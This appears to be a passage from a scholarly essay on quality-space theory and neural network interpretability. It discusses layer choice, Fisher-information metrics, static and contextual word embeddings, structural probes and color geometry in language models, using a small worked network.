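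We could arrange this for standardizing by giving the worked network a second question, with a score equal to a quarter of the second unit's value. The distances between the scores would then be 2 for A and B, 2 for A and C, and 2.83 for B and C, in the same proportions as the standardized distances. There is no obvious reason for training to produce this balance, and weight decay works against it because it tends to give units with large values large effects.

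Centering is better justified when a large value is nearly constant across inputs, as massive activations are. It removes the constant part, and Sun, Chen and colleagues showed directly that the model works without the variation that remains. Standardizing would still count that variation, though at a much smaller scale than raw distances do.

Spread would also be the right guide if every unit had random noise proportional to its usual variation, because a difference would then be detectable only if it were large compared with that variation. Most trained networks have no such noise. A researcher can instead hold a unit at its average value for all inputs and check whether the network's answers change. This measures how much the network uses the unit without assuming anything about its spread.

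## Choosing the layer

A researcher who has chosen a distance measure still has to choose a layer, because the same two inputs can be close together in one layer and far apart in another. For example, two photographs of the same street, one with a dog and one with a truck, may be close together in an early layer of an image classifier and far apart in a late one.

The worked network has one hidden layer, but we can insert a second one that contains a single unit. This unit multiplies the activation of the first unit in the first hidden layer by 5 and receives no input from the other unit. The read-out then multiplies the result by 0.2, so every answer stays the same. A and B are 8 apart in the first hidden layer and identical in the second, while the distance from A to C grows from 2 to 10. In a strictly layered network, no later layer can recover the difference between A and B.

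### From early layers to late ones

Guest and Love (2017), in *What the success of brain imaging implies about the neural code*, proposed a measure of how well a layer preserves similarity. They call a mapping functionally smooth if the similarity of two outputs is proportional to the similarity of the inputs that produced them. To measure this, they correlate the similarities of many pairs of inputs with the similarities of the corresponding activations.

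The first test used untrained networks with random weights. The inputs were a prototype, which was a list of 100 numbers, and copies of it with more and more noise. The correlation was 0.86 in the first layer and 0.22 in the eighth. Each layer of these networks squashes its values into the range from −1 to 1. After several layers, most values lie near one end or the other, so a small change in the input can flip many of them.

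Guest and Love then ran 40 photographs of banjos, guitars, mopeds, sports cars, lions, tigers, robins and partridges through Inception-v3, a trained image classifier. In a middle layer, the representations of lions were more similar to those of robins than to those of guitars. In a later layer, photographs of the same kind of thing still had similar representations, but mopeds were no more similar to sports cars than to robins. Guest and Love compare such layers to a hash function, which gives every input an arbitrary code. The comparison goes a little too far, because a hash function would also give unrelated codes to two photographs of tigers, which the late layer represents similarly.

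This result complicates HOT-4, the indicator that requires sparse and smooth coding. According to the 2023 assessment, all deep networks use smooth representation spaces. That is true at every layer if smoothness only means that activations change gradually as the input does, but in Guest and Love's stricter sense it depends on the layer. They also measured sparseness with the Gini coefficient, which is higher when fewer units carry most of the activity. It was 0.947 in the middle layer and 0.579 in the later one, so the middle layer was both smoother and sparser. Anyone who applies HOT-4 would have to say which layer needs to meet it.

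A late layer that has lost smoothness can still be as good a candidate for the network's own quality space. Grouping mopeds with sports cars is a human standard. If the classifier labels both with near certainty, an observer of its answers can tell mopeds from sports cars about as easily as mopeds from robins, and a layer that puts all three equally far apart matches what the observer can distinguish. The match may be imperfect, because the classifier might also give a photograph of a moped a 3 percent probability of "bicycle", and an observer with enough answers could detect that slight similarity.

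In *How deep is deep enough?*, Schilling, Metzner and colleagues (2018) measured how strongly inputs group by class in every layer of several networks. They standardized the units of a layer, then compared the average distance between inputs of the same class with the average distance between inputs of different classes. This value is 0 if the labels are shuffled and −1 if the classes separate perfectly. For handwritten digits, it fell steadily with depth. For CIFAR-10, a harder set of small color photographs, it stayed level or rose over about the first five layers and then fell.

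Class separation followed the same curve from layer to layer in networks with 3, 7, 11 and 15 layers, all trained on CIFAR-10, so the fifth layer of a 7-layer network separated the classes about as well as the fifth layer of a 15-layer one. This counts against choosing a layer by its relative depth, at least in simple networks like these.

Late layers seem to group inputs mainly by the categories that training rewarded. When Schilling and colleagues tested ResNet50 on photographs from classes it had not learned, the rapid fall did not occur in any of its 175 layers. The photographs were also difficult in themselves, so the change of classes may not be the only reason.

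### The middle layers of language models

Many applications use a language model's final layer to represent a text. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested every layer of several models on 32 tasks, such as classifying texts and grouping similar ones. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one. The average gain was between 2 and 16 percent, and the best layer was often near the middle. Picking the best of many layers exaggerates the gain a little, because even if all the layers were equally good, noise would usually make one of them score higher than the last. That could matter for a gain of 2 percent but hardly for one of 16 percent.

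To explain the pattern, Skean and colleagues computed seven measures at each layer. Three describe how widely activations spread, three describe how little they change when someone introduces small typing errors into the text, and one, curvature, is the average angle by which the path through the activations turns from word to word. The central measure is an entropy,

−Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the share of the activations' total squared length that lies along the *i*-th of their main directions. It is low when a few directions dominate. In Pythia, a family of models trained to predict the next word piece, the entropy within a text dips sharply in the middle layers. All seven measures were strongly associated with task scores across the layers of one Pythia model.

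Skean and colleagues interpret the dip as the model filtering out noise. It may instead come from a single massive activation, which Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues showed can make a whole text's activations look anisotropic. If 100 activations of length 1 are all at right angles to one another, the entropy is 4.6, and lengthening one of them to 1,000 lowers it to about 0.0015. Entropy can therefore dip even if the model has not compressed what it represents about most of the words.

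Four image models that do not predict an image piece by piece improved all the way to the last layer. A fifth, AIM, which predicts each patch from the ones before it, peaked in the middle, as language models do. Skean and colleagues conclude that this kind of training causes the bottleneck in the middle. Such training cannot be the only cause of the middle layers' advantage, since they report the same advantage for BERT, which learns by filling in missing words.

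*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) reviews a set of studies in which the similarity structures of different single-language models grew more alike through the late-intermediate layers and then diverged at the last. It also reports that in multilingual models, agreement between languages grew until about three-quarters of the way through the layers and then declined. Plausibly, the first and last layers deal with the particular language, while those between represent meaning more generally.

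The middle layers may well be the best place to look for a text's meaning, but the task scores come from classifiers and clustering methods that researchers apply from outside, so the scores measure what someone else could easily get out of a layer. Skean and colleagues suggest that the last layer may become too specialized to the model's training task. That specialization would count in favor of using the last layer for the quality space, because the model makes its discriminations by doing that task.

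### Four rules for choosing

The oldest rule picks the layer that best matches a space measured from behavior. Its standard example is the brain-imaging result that activity patterns for different hues form a color circle in area V4 but not in V1. But Brouwer and Heeger (2009), in *Decoding and Reconstructing Color from Responses in Human Visual Cortex*, found that the hues were easier to tell apart in V1 than in V4. With all the data combined, a classifier identified the hue correctly 93 percent of the time from V1 and 73 percent from V4. Chance was 12.5 percent.

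A further test supports the choice of V4. Brouwer and Heeger fitted a model of color tuning to seven of the hues and tested whether it could identify the eighth. In V1, accuracy fell from 81 percent for hues in the fitted set to 45 percent for new ones, while in V4 it fell very little. The V1 pattern for orange does not lie halfway between those for red and yellow, so a model can't identify a new hue from its neighbors. Choosing by match has the advantage of picking out a layer whose order extends to stimuli that weren't used to choose it.

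The ranking of areas by accuracy is less certain. *Representation of Cone-Opponent Color Space in Macaque Early Visual Cortices* (2022) used optical imaging in monkeys and found that hue decoding improved from V1 to V2 to V4, the opposite order. The studies differ in species and method, so they don't strictly conflict. Brouwer and Heeger also warn that a scan can miss color-selective neurons if different preferences are mixed evenly within each small volume the scanner measures.

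In an artificial network, choosing the layer whose similarity structure best matches behavior is a poor rule, whether we use human behavior or the network's own. Matching human behavior picks the layer whose similarity structure is most like ours, even if the network doesn't use that structure. In the color map with a winner-take-all read-out, for example, the distances match ours but nothing later in the system uses them. If we match the network's own discriminations, the best match is always the output distribution, which contains no inner state that could enable those discriminations.

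Another rule is to alter each layer and choose the one with the largest effect on the output. This respects the use test and excludes layers that match by coincidence, but the size of the effect depends on scale. In the extended worked network, adding 1 to the first unit of the first hidden layer raises the score for "yes" by 1, and adding 1 to the unit in the second hidden layer raises it by 0.2, so the first layer looks five times as influential. Dividing the second layer's values by 50 and multiplying its outgoing weight by 50 makes it ten times as influential as the first, with every answer unchanged. Replacing whole activations avoids the scale problem but produces a tie, because giving A the activation of C changes the probability of "yes" from 0.73 to 0.95 at either layer.

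A large effect may also be unrelated to differences between stimuli. For example, LLaMA2-7B depends on massive activations that can be the same for every input.

One could instead choose the last layer of the perceptual part of the system. Rosenthal's qualities are properties of perceptual states, and localist theories of consciousness also focus on sensory areas. In a vision-language model with a separate encoder, everything the language model can use from a picture passes through the encoder's final activations, so these must differ for any pictures that the whole model tells apart. But they can also differ for pictures that the whole model cannot tell apart, as Fu and colleagues found when reading encoders directly gave far better results than using the whole models built on them. The rule also doesn't apply to a language model that takes only text, and an image classifier has no obvious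 point where perceiving stops and deciding begins.

Finally, we could decline to choose a single layer. The theory identifies qualities with whatever enables the discriminations, and that need not be in one place. Skip connections let later layers draw on information from several earlier ones, and different tasks may depend on different depths. But if we pool all the layers' activations and measure distances in the pool, the irrelevant differences come back. In the extended network, A becomes (1, 1, 5), B becomes (1, 9, 5) and C becomes (3, 1, 15). A and B are again 8 apart, almost as far as A and C, which are 10.2 apart. Using more than one layer is therefore reasonable only if we don't count every layer's raw distances as part of the space.

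### Moving the activation to decide between two layers

The match rule and the influence rule each use half of the relevant evidence. An intervention can combine them by testing whether equal distances in a layer have equal effects on what the network discriminates. For two layers, the test has five steps.

1. Present a stimulus and record its activation at both layers.
2. At one layer, move the activation a set distance in a chosen direction, leave the weights and all other inputs alone, and run the rest of the network.
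3. Measure how well an observer can tell the new answers from the original ones, using a fixed number of sampled answers.
4. Adjust the distance until she is right 75 percent of the time. This is the JND for that direction at that layer.
5. Repeat for many directions and stimuli, then do the same at the other layer.

If a layer's Euclidean distance were the distance in the quality space, the JND would have the same length in every direction and from every starting point. The better layer is the one that comes closer to this. Multiplying all of a layer's values by the same factor doesn't affect the comparison, because it scales every JND at that layer equally.

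With 100 answers to each stimulus, the extended network gives the following JNDs.

| Starting point and direction | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| From A, along the unit that affects the answers | 0.22 | 1.1 |
| From C, along the unit that affects the answers | 0.45 | 2.25 |
| From A, along the unused unit | No step is large enough | There is no such unit |

The second layer is clearly the better choice. Its JNDs differ by a factor of two between A and C, while the first layer's range from 0.22 to infinity.

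The directions should mostly run from the activation of one real stimulus to that of another. Otherwise the step may lead to activations that no input ever produces, and the network's response to those is little evidence of which stimuli it can distinguish. It also helps to try several step sizes, to check whether the layer meets the organization criterion of Paßler and Doerig. In the color map with a winner-take-all read-out, moving the pattern for red towards the pattern for orange doesn't change the answer until halfway, when it flips. Without noise, a researcher who tried only one step size would see either no effect or a complete one.

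The result still depends on the particular weights. If both units of a layer affected the output, rescaling one could make its JND ten times as long as the other's. The layer could then do worse in the comparison only because an engineer had rescaled a unit.

### Measuring every layer by its effect on the output

The solution is to measure a step at any layer by the change it produces in the output distribution, which is how the pullback of Fisher information works. This makes layers comparable because their steps now have the same unit. Let *K* be the Jacobian from an earlier layer to a later one. A small step δ in the earlier layer becomes the step *K*δ in the later one. If *G*₂ is the metric at the later layer, the metric at the earlier one is

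*G*₁ = *K*ᵀ*G*₂*K*

The step's squared length is δᵀ*G*₁δ in the earlier layer and (*K*δ)ᵀ*G*₂(*K*δ) in the later one, and the two are equal. In the extended network, a step of 0.1 at A along the first unit becomes a step of 0.5 in the second hidden layer, and both have length 0.044. The path from A to C has length 0.65 in either layer, and the path from A to B has length zero.

For a strictly layered network, then, the choice of layer largely stops mattering, because a gradually changing stimulus traces a path of the same length at every layer. We still have to decide which shortcuts to allow, such as the direct route from red to yellow that avoids orange. If an early layer codes the hue of a light on a single unit, every path from red to yellow in that layer runs through orange. The direct route, which is half as long, exists only in the space of all possible output distributions.

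In general, every path in an earlier layer has a counterpart of equal length in a later one, but the later layer may also contain shorter paths. The shortest distance between two stimuli can therefore shrink with depth but cannot grow. Restricting the paths to those that real stimuli trace makes the distance the same in every layer.

### Why the other inputs matter

The intervention holds everything else fixed, and the result may depend on what is held fixed. In the original worked network, when a researcher holds the first question fixed, A and B are 0 apart by path length and A and C are 0.65 apart. With the second question, for which the score for "yes" is a quarter of the second hidden unit, A and B are 0.82 apart and A and C are 0 apart. Neither set of distances is wrong, so it is sensible, as with prompts, to vary the other inputs and keep the largest effect.

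Something similar seems to happen in people. *Neural Hierarchy of Color Categorization* (2021) concludes that when a person is actively categorizing colors, signals from higher areas probably cause visual areas to arrange the colors by category. A researcher might therefore choose a different brain area depending on the task people were doing.

In a vision-language model with a separate encoder, the encoder produces the same activations for a picture whatever the question, but the language model's states also depend on the words. To compare the two fairly, a researcher would have to use the same range of questions for both.

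Transformers add another difficulty because each layer holds one state for every word piece. Suppose a model reads "The car is red" and then answers a question about the car's color. Changing the state at "red" in an early layer may change the answer. By a later layer, attention may already have copied the color to the word piece from which the model predicts its answer, and then the same change at "red" would do nothing. If the researcher changes only that state, the later layer will appear not to use the color. To avoid this, the researcher has to replace the states at every word piece with those the model would have produced for a car of a slightly different color.

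## Fixed word embeddings and context-dependent states

A language model starts from a table with one row of numbers for each word piece in its vocabulary. In GPT-2 the table has 50,257 rows of 768 numbers. When "bank" occurs in a prompt, the model looks up its row, called its static embedding, which is the same in "the river bank" and "the savings bank". Each block of the network then adds something to the embedding, partly based on information that attention brings from earlier words. The states of the two "banks" therefore begin to differ in the first block and keep changing in later ones.

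A word has a single static embedding but indefinitely many later states. According to a theorem by Nikolaou and colleagues, different prompts almost never give the same final state at their last word piece, so "bank" has as many final states as there are prompts that end with it. The distance between two words is therefore fixed in the embedding table but changes with the prompt in the later states.

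### How much one vector explains

In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) measured how far three early models, ELMo, BERT and GPT-2, depart from a single vector per word. He collected sentences in which the same words recur and kept the words that appeared in at least five contexts. For each word and layer, he computed the share of the variance in the word's states that one direction explains,

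σ₁² / Σ σᵢ²

where each σᵢ² is the amount that lies along one of the states' main directions. Because activations in general spread mostly along a few directions, he subtracted the share that one direction explains for randomly chosen words.

After this subtraction, one vector explained less than 5 percent of the variance on average in every layer of all three models. Without the subtraction, the share was below 5 percent in ELMo and BERT, but about 30 percent in layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2. Two uses of the same word remained more alike than two different words, but less so in higher layers.

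The words whose states varied most across contexts included "the", "of" and "to", which are not ambiguous in the way "bank" is. Ethayarajh concludes that the variation comes from the variety of contexts a word appears in, rather than from its having several meanings, and that the models don't simply assign each word one of a few senses.

The 5 percent figure probably describes variation around a word's average state, not how much of each state a fixed vector captures. If a word's states have equal lengths and an average cosine similarity of 0.6, the formula gives a share of at least 60 percent. In layers 2 to 8 of GPT-2, even random words had an average cosine of about 0.6, yet the reported share is about 30 percent. A fixed vector can be close to every state without capturing the variation between them. For example, the vector (10, 0) accounts for 99 percent of the squared length of the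 states (10, 1) and (10, −1), but for none of the difference between them. The study is good evidence that the differences between a word's uses point in many directions, but weaker evidence about how close a fixed vector comes to each state.

### Words that rearrange to fit a prompt

A prompt can also change which words are neighbors. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, placed 16 common words at random on a four-by-four grid. They produced a prompt by walking randomly from neighbor to neighbor and listing each word they reached. The prompt never mentioned a grid. Llama-3.1-8B had to continue the list with a valid neighbor of the last word.

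They averaged each word's states over the latest 50 words of the prompt and plotted the averages along the two directions of greatest spread. With a long enough prompt, the averages from layer 26 formed a grid. In a similar experiment with words arranged in a ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6, as their ordinary meanings would suggest, but almost opposite each other in layer 26, matching their positions on the ring.

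To measure the change, Park and colleagues used the Dirichlet energy,

Σ *A*ᵢⱼ ‖*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ‖²

where *h*ᵢ is the average state of word *i*, and *A*ᵢⱼ is 1 if words *i* and *j* are neighbors on the grid and 0 otherwise. The energy falls as neighbors move closer together. It reached its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy began to rise quickly.

Familiar structure sometimes persisted. When the prompt placed the days of the week on a ring in scrambled order, the two directions of greatest spread in the model's states still showed the ordinary week, and the new ring appeared only in the third and fourth. Given enough of the prompt, the model's predictions nevertheless followed the new ring. Raw distances between these states therefore fail the match test, because they mostly reflect an order that the predictions did not follow.

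It is disputed whether the rearranged states produce the predictions. Arditi (2026) points out in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* that a simpler rule solves the task: when a word reappears, predict the word that followed it earlier in the prompt. Consecutive words in the walk are always neighbors on the grid, so this rule gives valid answers even if the model doesn't represent the grid. Disabling the attention heads that carry out the rule made the model substantially worse at the task.

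The grid could then be a by-product. Suppose two words that often appear side by side have the states (1, 0) and (0, 1), and attention adds half of each state to the other. The states become (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), and the distance between them falls from 1.41 to 0.71. This mixing would lower the energy even if nothing later in the network used the result.

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, argue that both mechanisms operate. They mixed walks on a grid with walks on a ring that used the same 16 words, and found both layouts in the model's states at once, in perpendicular directions. They also replaced the last word's state in one kind of prompt with the state from the other kind. In late layers, this almost completely transferred the model's preference for one structure. That is weak evidence that the model uses the layout, because a state that late already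 contains most of the prediction, however the model arrived at it.

Their steering experiment is more informative. They added the average difference between grid states and ring states to the model's states in new ring prompts. This recovered about 45 percent of the difference in preference, while random directions of the same length had almost no effect. Some trace of the overall structure seems to affect the answers, although the method worked much worse for individual connections that the prompt had not shown.

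Even if a model uses the new layout, it may do so only in limited ways. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) reproduced the rearrangement in four open models in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*. The models predicted valid words when they continued a walk immediately, but struggled when the walk was in the user's message and a few formatting marks came before the answer. Their states reflected the layout about equally well in both cases.

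In another task, Lepori and colleagues followed the walk with examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the one two steps below it on the grid. The models scored about 40 percent on the four-by-four grid. When the prompt stated each word's coordinates, some models scored above 75 percent, so the rule itself was not the main obstacle. The rearranged states passed the use test in one task but largely failed it in others that required the same information.

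### The case for the fixed table

Every use of a word starts from the same row in the table of static embeddings, so comparing words by their rows doesn't require choosing a prompt or a layer. The table also limits what the model can distinguish, because if two words had identical rows, no context could make the model treat them differently.

A single vector per word can also be informative. Ethayarajh reduced each word's states in the first layer of BERT to their main direction. On a standard test of word similarity, which measures only agreement with human judgments, the resulting vectors scored 0.315, against 0.194 for GloVe, an older method that learns fixed vectors directly.

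It is less clear that the embeddings in the table lie on or near a smooth surface, or manifold, as many methods assume. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) tested this in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* by counting how many tokens (word pieces) lie within a given distance of each token. Doubling the distance multiplies the count by about four on a flat sheet and by about two on a line. The local dimension is therefore the slope on a plot of the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of the distance, and it shouldn't change abruptly on a smooth, gently curved surface.

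| Model | Tokens in vocabulary | Tokens with a significant change in slope |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 |

Only about one token in a thousand failed the test, and most of those were word fragments or pieces that can only begin a word. Passing the test doesn't show that a token's surroundings are smooth, and the test can't distinguish a break in the surface from a very sharp bend. Robinson and colleagues also found that the local dimension varied a great deal from token to token, which wouldn't happen on a single surface.

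They also argue that context doesn't reliably remove the irregularities. They prove that if the set of single tokens isn't smooth, the set of token sequences can't be smooth at every length, and that under certain conditions the irregularities carry through to the output of a typical transformer. They expect prompts that contain irregular tokens to produce less stable answers, but they leave testing this to others.

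A rough surface still has distances, so this result doesn't rule out the table as a quality space. A bigger problem is that there is nothing between the table's points. An experimenter can make a red patch slightly more orange, but can't present a word slightly closer to "orange" than "red" is. The model only receives rows from its table, so there are no just-noticeable differences (JNDs) between words.

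The distances in the table also stay the same when the model's discriminations change. Suppose the activations of A, B and C in the worked network are the static embeddings of three words, and the rest of the prompt determines whether the network answers the question about the first unit or the second. By path length, A is 0 from B and 0.65 from C for the first question, and 0.82 from B and 0 from C for the second. A and B should therefore have the same position for the first question and different positions for the second, which is impossible with a fixed distance. The network only responds to a word together with a question, so no context-free discrimination could determine which distance is correct.

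### Colors and their surroundings

Depending on context does not count against the later states, because human color experience also depends on what is nearby. A gray patch looks slightly green against a red background, and a gray picture of a banana tends to look slightly yellow. Rosenthal does not think these effects threaten his theory, because it aims to map all the qualities a perceiver can have, not to predict which one a stimulus will produce on a given occasion. He adds that JND tests can easily avoid these effects.

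A word's state can change with its context and still belong to a quality space. "Bank" after "river" and "bank" after "savings" would be like one gray patch that looks different on two backgrounds. The word's fixed embedding is more like the response of the eye's cones to the patch, which stays roughly the same when only the background changes. Seeing the color requires that response, but the patch's place in color space also depends on the background.

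The analogy is limited because a language model has no obvious equivalent of the plain gray background on which an experimenter can show every patch. Presenting each word alone would put it first in the text, where massive activations make almost all word pieces look alike in the middle layers. Changing the background also usually preserves the order of colors, so that orange still falls between red and yellow, whereas the ring prompt moved "orange" from beside "apple" to the opposite side.

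We could describe that change as a new space, or as two words moving to new places in the same space. The network's weights are the same for every prompt, so the states of all the words in a prompt together determine the answer, and how easily two such sets of states can be told apart does not depend on which prompts produced them. Similarity depends on context only when we consider one word's state apart from the others.

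### Stimuli, words and momentary states

Three spaces are easy to confuse. A space of stimuli orders the things a perceiver can tell apart, such as shades of color. A space of words orders the vocabulary, with one position per word for all its uses. A space of momentary states orders the states the system is in as it processes particular inputs.

Quality-space theory describes a space of stimuli and a space of momentary states derived from it, but no separate space of words. For a model that reads only text, the counterpart of a colored patch in a scene is a word at a particular place in a particular text, because that is what the model responds to. A space of color words would also not be a space of colors, even if the two had the same shape, which experiments on color words try to show.

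### One space for each context

The theory allows a perceiver's quality space to change over time. We could likewise let a model's space change with context, building one for each prompt from what the model can tell apart when different words fill the same position in that prompt.

Comparing these spaces requires a rule. Vision scientists ask an observer to adjust a patch on one background until it matches a patch on another. The counterpart for a model is to match a word in one prompt with the word in a second prompt that leads to the same answers to the same later questions. This links positions across contexts without requiring the distances within each context to agree.

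Combining the distances into a single space is harder. If we average them, the result depends on how often each context occurs. In the worked example, when nine in ten prompts are about the first unit, A is 0.08 from B and 0.59 from C. When nine in ten are about the second unit, A is 0.74 from B and 0.07 from C.

Using the greatest distance across prompts is reasonable for a small step in an activation, but it fails for words. A researcher can write a prompt that tests whether a word is "scarlet", and a competent model will answer "yes" for that word and "no" for any other. The same can be done for every word, so every pair reaches the maximum path length of about 3.14, and the distances no longer show which words are more alike. To avoid this, a researcher has to restrict the questions to one family of properties, such as size or brightness. The theory does the same when it gives color and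 pitch separate spaces.

Within such a family, different contexts may reveal different dimensions of one space. Suppose an observer gets equally many answers to each of the two questions from the worked network. Fisher information from independent answers adds, so the squared path lengths add too. A is then 0.82 from B and 0.65 from C, and B is 1.05 from C, so the three words form a right triangle. The two questions no longer conflict, just as questions about hue and brightness do not.

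The scrambled weekdays may likewise each have one position in the ordinary week and another in the ring. The ring position would belong to the model's space only in prompts that supply the ring and, given what Lepori and colleagues found, perhaps only while the model is continuing the list.

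## Spaces found by probes

Raw distances between activations can fail to show a structure that the activations contain, as they mostly did with the scrambled ring of weekdays. A researcher who knows which structure to look for can search for the directions that carry it, usually by training a probe on the activations while keeping the network's weights fixed.

### Probes for labels and probes for distances

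A linear probe computes a weighted sum of a layer's units for each possible label and picks the label with the largest sum. With only two labels, one sum is enough. In the worked network, a probe could subtract 5 from the value of the second hidden unit. This gives −4 for A and C and 4 for B, so the sign separates B from the other two stimuli.

A probe can also learn a distance. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, used one to look for grammar in language models. Linguists draw the grammar of a sentence as a tree of links between words, and the distance between two words is the number of links between them. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", the words "chef" and "was" are one link apart, because the chef is the one out of food. "Store" and "was" are four links apart, although they are next to each other in the sentence.

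The probe is a matrix *L* (Hewitt and Manning call it B, but B is already a stimulus in the worked network). For two words with activations *x* and *y*, the squared distance after applying *L* is

(*x* − *y*)ᵀ*M*(*x* − *y*), where *M* = *L*ᵀ*L*

Training adjusts *L* to bring these squared distances as close as possible to the number of links between each pair of words, across many sentences that people have parsed. Hewitt and Manning found matrices that do this well for ELMo and BERT, but not for simpler baselines.

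Squared distances can fit trees that ordinary distances cannot. Suppose one word links to three others, so that it is 1 from each of them and they are 2 from one another. With ordinary distances, the central word would have to lie exactly halfway between every pair, which is impossible for three separate points. With squared distances, we can put the central word at the origin and each of the others one unit along its own axis. Hewitt's blog post, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, reports that squared distances also performed considerably better in practice.

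Like the matrix *G* in Fisher information, the matrix *M* gives a length to every small step in a layer. But *G* comes from the network's later layers, while *M* comes from a target that the researcher supplied.

### How much the target contributes

In the worked network, a distance probe can fit very different targets without any error.

| Target distances (A to B, A to C, B to C) | First unit's entry in *M* | Second unit's entry | Entry linking the two |
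|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.65, 0.65 (path lengths from the network's answers) | 0.106 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.25 | 0.016 | 0.031 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0.016 | 0 |

The probe fits the last target just as well, even though that target puts A and C in the same place and B apart from them, the opposite of what the network's answers imply. It can do this because the matrix has three adjustable numbers and only three distances to match. When a real layer has more units than there are stimuli, a probe can normally reproduce any arrangement of the stimuli that is possible in Euclidean space.

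The obvious precaution is to test the probe on stimuli it wasn't fitted to. Suppose we add stimulus D, with activation (6, 1), and use the matrix fitted to the network's own answers. The probe predicts a distance of 0.98 between C and D, but their path length is only 0.34. No other matrix would fix this. A, C and D lie on one line in the layer, with C and D 1.5 times as far apart as A and C, and any fixed matrix preserves that ratio. The path lengths don't keep it, because the network discriminates less finely where it is nearly certain of its answer. So even a probe with the right target can't recover the network's quality space if it uses the same metric everywhere.

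*A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (2021) removes the probe's restriction to linear maps, which makes it more likely to fit such cases but also freer to fit the wrong ones. The polar probe, which *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) applies to newer models, changes the target instead, also recovering the type and direction of each grammatical link.

Some researchers deliberately fit a network's output to a human similarity space. *Mapping Images to Psychological Similarity Spaces Using Neural Networks* (Bechberger and Kypridemou, 2018) fitted a linear regression from an image classifier's activations to a space built from people's similarity judgments of 64 unfamiliar objects. *Grounding Psychological Shape Space in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Bechberger and Kühnberger, 2021) trained networks to place line drawings in a four-dimensional space based on 62 people's ratings. The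 networks can place new stimuli, whereas multidimensional scaling can only place stimuli that people have rated. This is useful for building a machine that represents shapes as we do, but the resulting space is the human quality space rather than the network's own.

### Color in language models

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) ran the best-known test of a sensory space in language models, in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* They used a dataset in which 51 people each named 330 color chips, and located the chips in CIELAB, a color space designed so that distances match perceived differences. They then compared this space with the activations of BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA for color words in several kinds of context, including 366 simple sentences per word.

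Abdou and colleagues also made one comparison without a probe. For the 18 most common color words, they correlated the similarities between words in each model with the similarities between the corresponding colors. The correlation (Kendall's τ, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical order) was 0.24 in the best layer of BERT for the simple sentences and 0.23 for fastText, an older method that gives each word a fixed vector. Both correlations are modest but significantly above zero.

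For the other comparison, Abdou and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict each chip's three CIELAB coordinates. As a control, they trained the same probe after shuffling the coordinates among the chips. The proportion of variance explained was higher on the real data than on the shuffled data by up to 0.76 for BERT and 0.78 for ELECTRA. But the difference was also 0.72 for fastText, and 0.70 to 0.72 for statistics of which words occur near each other.

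The probe's success probably depends more on how people named the chips than on the models. A text model has no activation for a color chip, so Abdou and colleagues gave each chip the average of the vectors for its names, weighted by how many people had used each name. Neighboring chips get similar mixtures of names, so their averages are similar whatever the vectors are. If the 18 word vectors are linearly independent, a probe with no penalty on its weights would make the same predictions from any other linearly independent set, even random vectors. The actual probe had a penalty, so the vectors made some difference. Shuffling the coordinates doesn't expose the problem, because it also breaks the link between the names and the colors. The weaker correlation between words is therefore better evidence about the models.

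Studies of newer models also find a modest match. Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026), in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, compared activations for color descriptions with CIELAB in models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. On samples of 122 English descriptions, alignment on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.20 to 0.26 in the best layer, usually a very early one, and 0.08 to 0.17 in the last. Peak alignment was three to four times higher for descriptions with a basic color word, such as "bright red", than for those without one, such as "dull teal".

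A linear probe sorted descriptions into warm and cool colors with 96.7 percent accuracy at layer 6 of Mistral, so a property can be easy to decode from a layer whose overall distances match color space poorly. Loyola and colleagues argue that alignment predicts how well probes do, citing a correlation of 0.70 across the layers of one model. But only 12.5 percent of their 120 correlations of this kind were significant, and chance would produce about 5 percent at the usual threshold.

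In *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, Singh and Chopra (2026) prompted four models with color codes such as "#9B081A" and, without training a probe, compared cosine distances between the activations with human similarity judgments. A color wheel formed in the early-middle layers and faded in later ones. They found similar patterns for pitch and taste, but the emotion space persisted into later layers.

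The peak is at somewhat different depths in the two studies, perhaps because a color word's embedding already reflects how people use the word, while a model has to work out a color from the characters of a code. The codes also contain the amounts of red, green and blue, so some of the wheel may come from those numbers. Singh and Chopra caution that a match with human geometry isn't evidence of human-like perception.

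Language models look less human in tests of similarity judgments. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025), a language model's representations predicted 52 percent of people's similarity judgments about everyday things, against a ceiling of 68 percent set by agreement between people. The seven properties on which the predictions failed most often were all colors. None of these comparisons establishes which colors a language model can itself tell apart.

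### Decodable but not used

The probe on the worked network's second unit separates A from B perfectly, but no output depends on that unit. The same thing happens on a larger scale in vision-language models whose encoders hold information that the whole model fails to use. Hewitt concedes in a blog post that a probe shows only whether a model encodes something in a form that the probe can extract, not whether the model has learned it.

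Probes also fail part of the rewriting test. If we divide the second unit's values by ten, a retrained probe can multiply its weight on that unit by ten and do as well as before. But if we delete the unit, the probe can no longer separate A from B, even though the network's answers stay the same.

Researchers have three main safeguards against reading too much into a probe, and they guard against different mistakes.

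### Random labels

A probe may succeed because it has learned the task itself, with little help from the structure of the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, checked for this by giving each word a random label that stayed the same in every sentence. A probe can learn these labels only by memorizing them word by word. Its selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random-label task. They trained probes to identify parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the first layer of ELMo.

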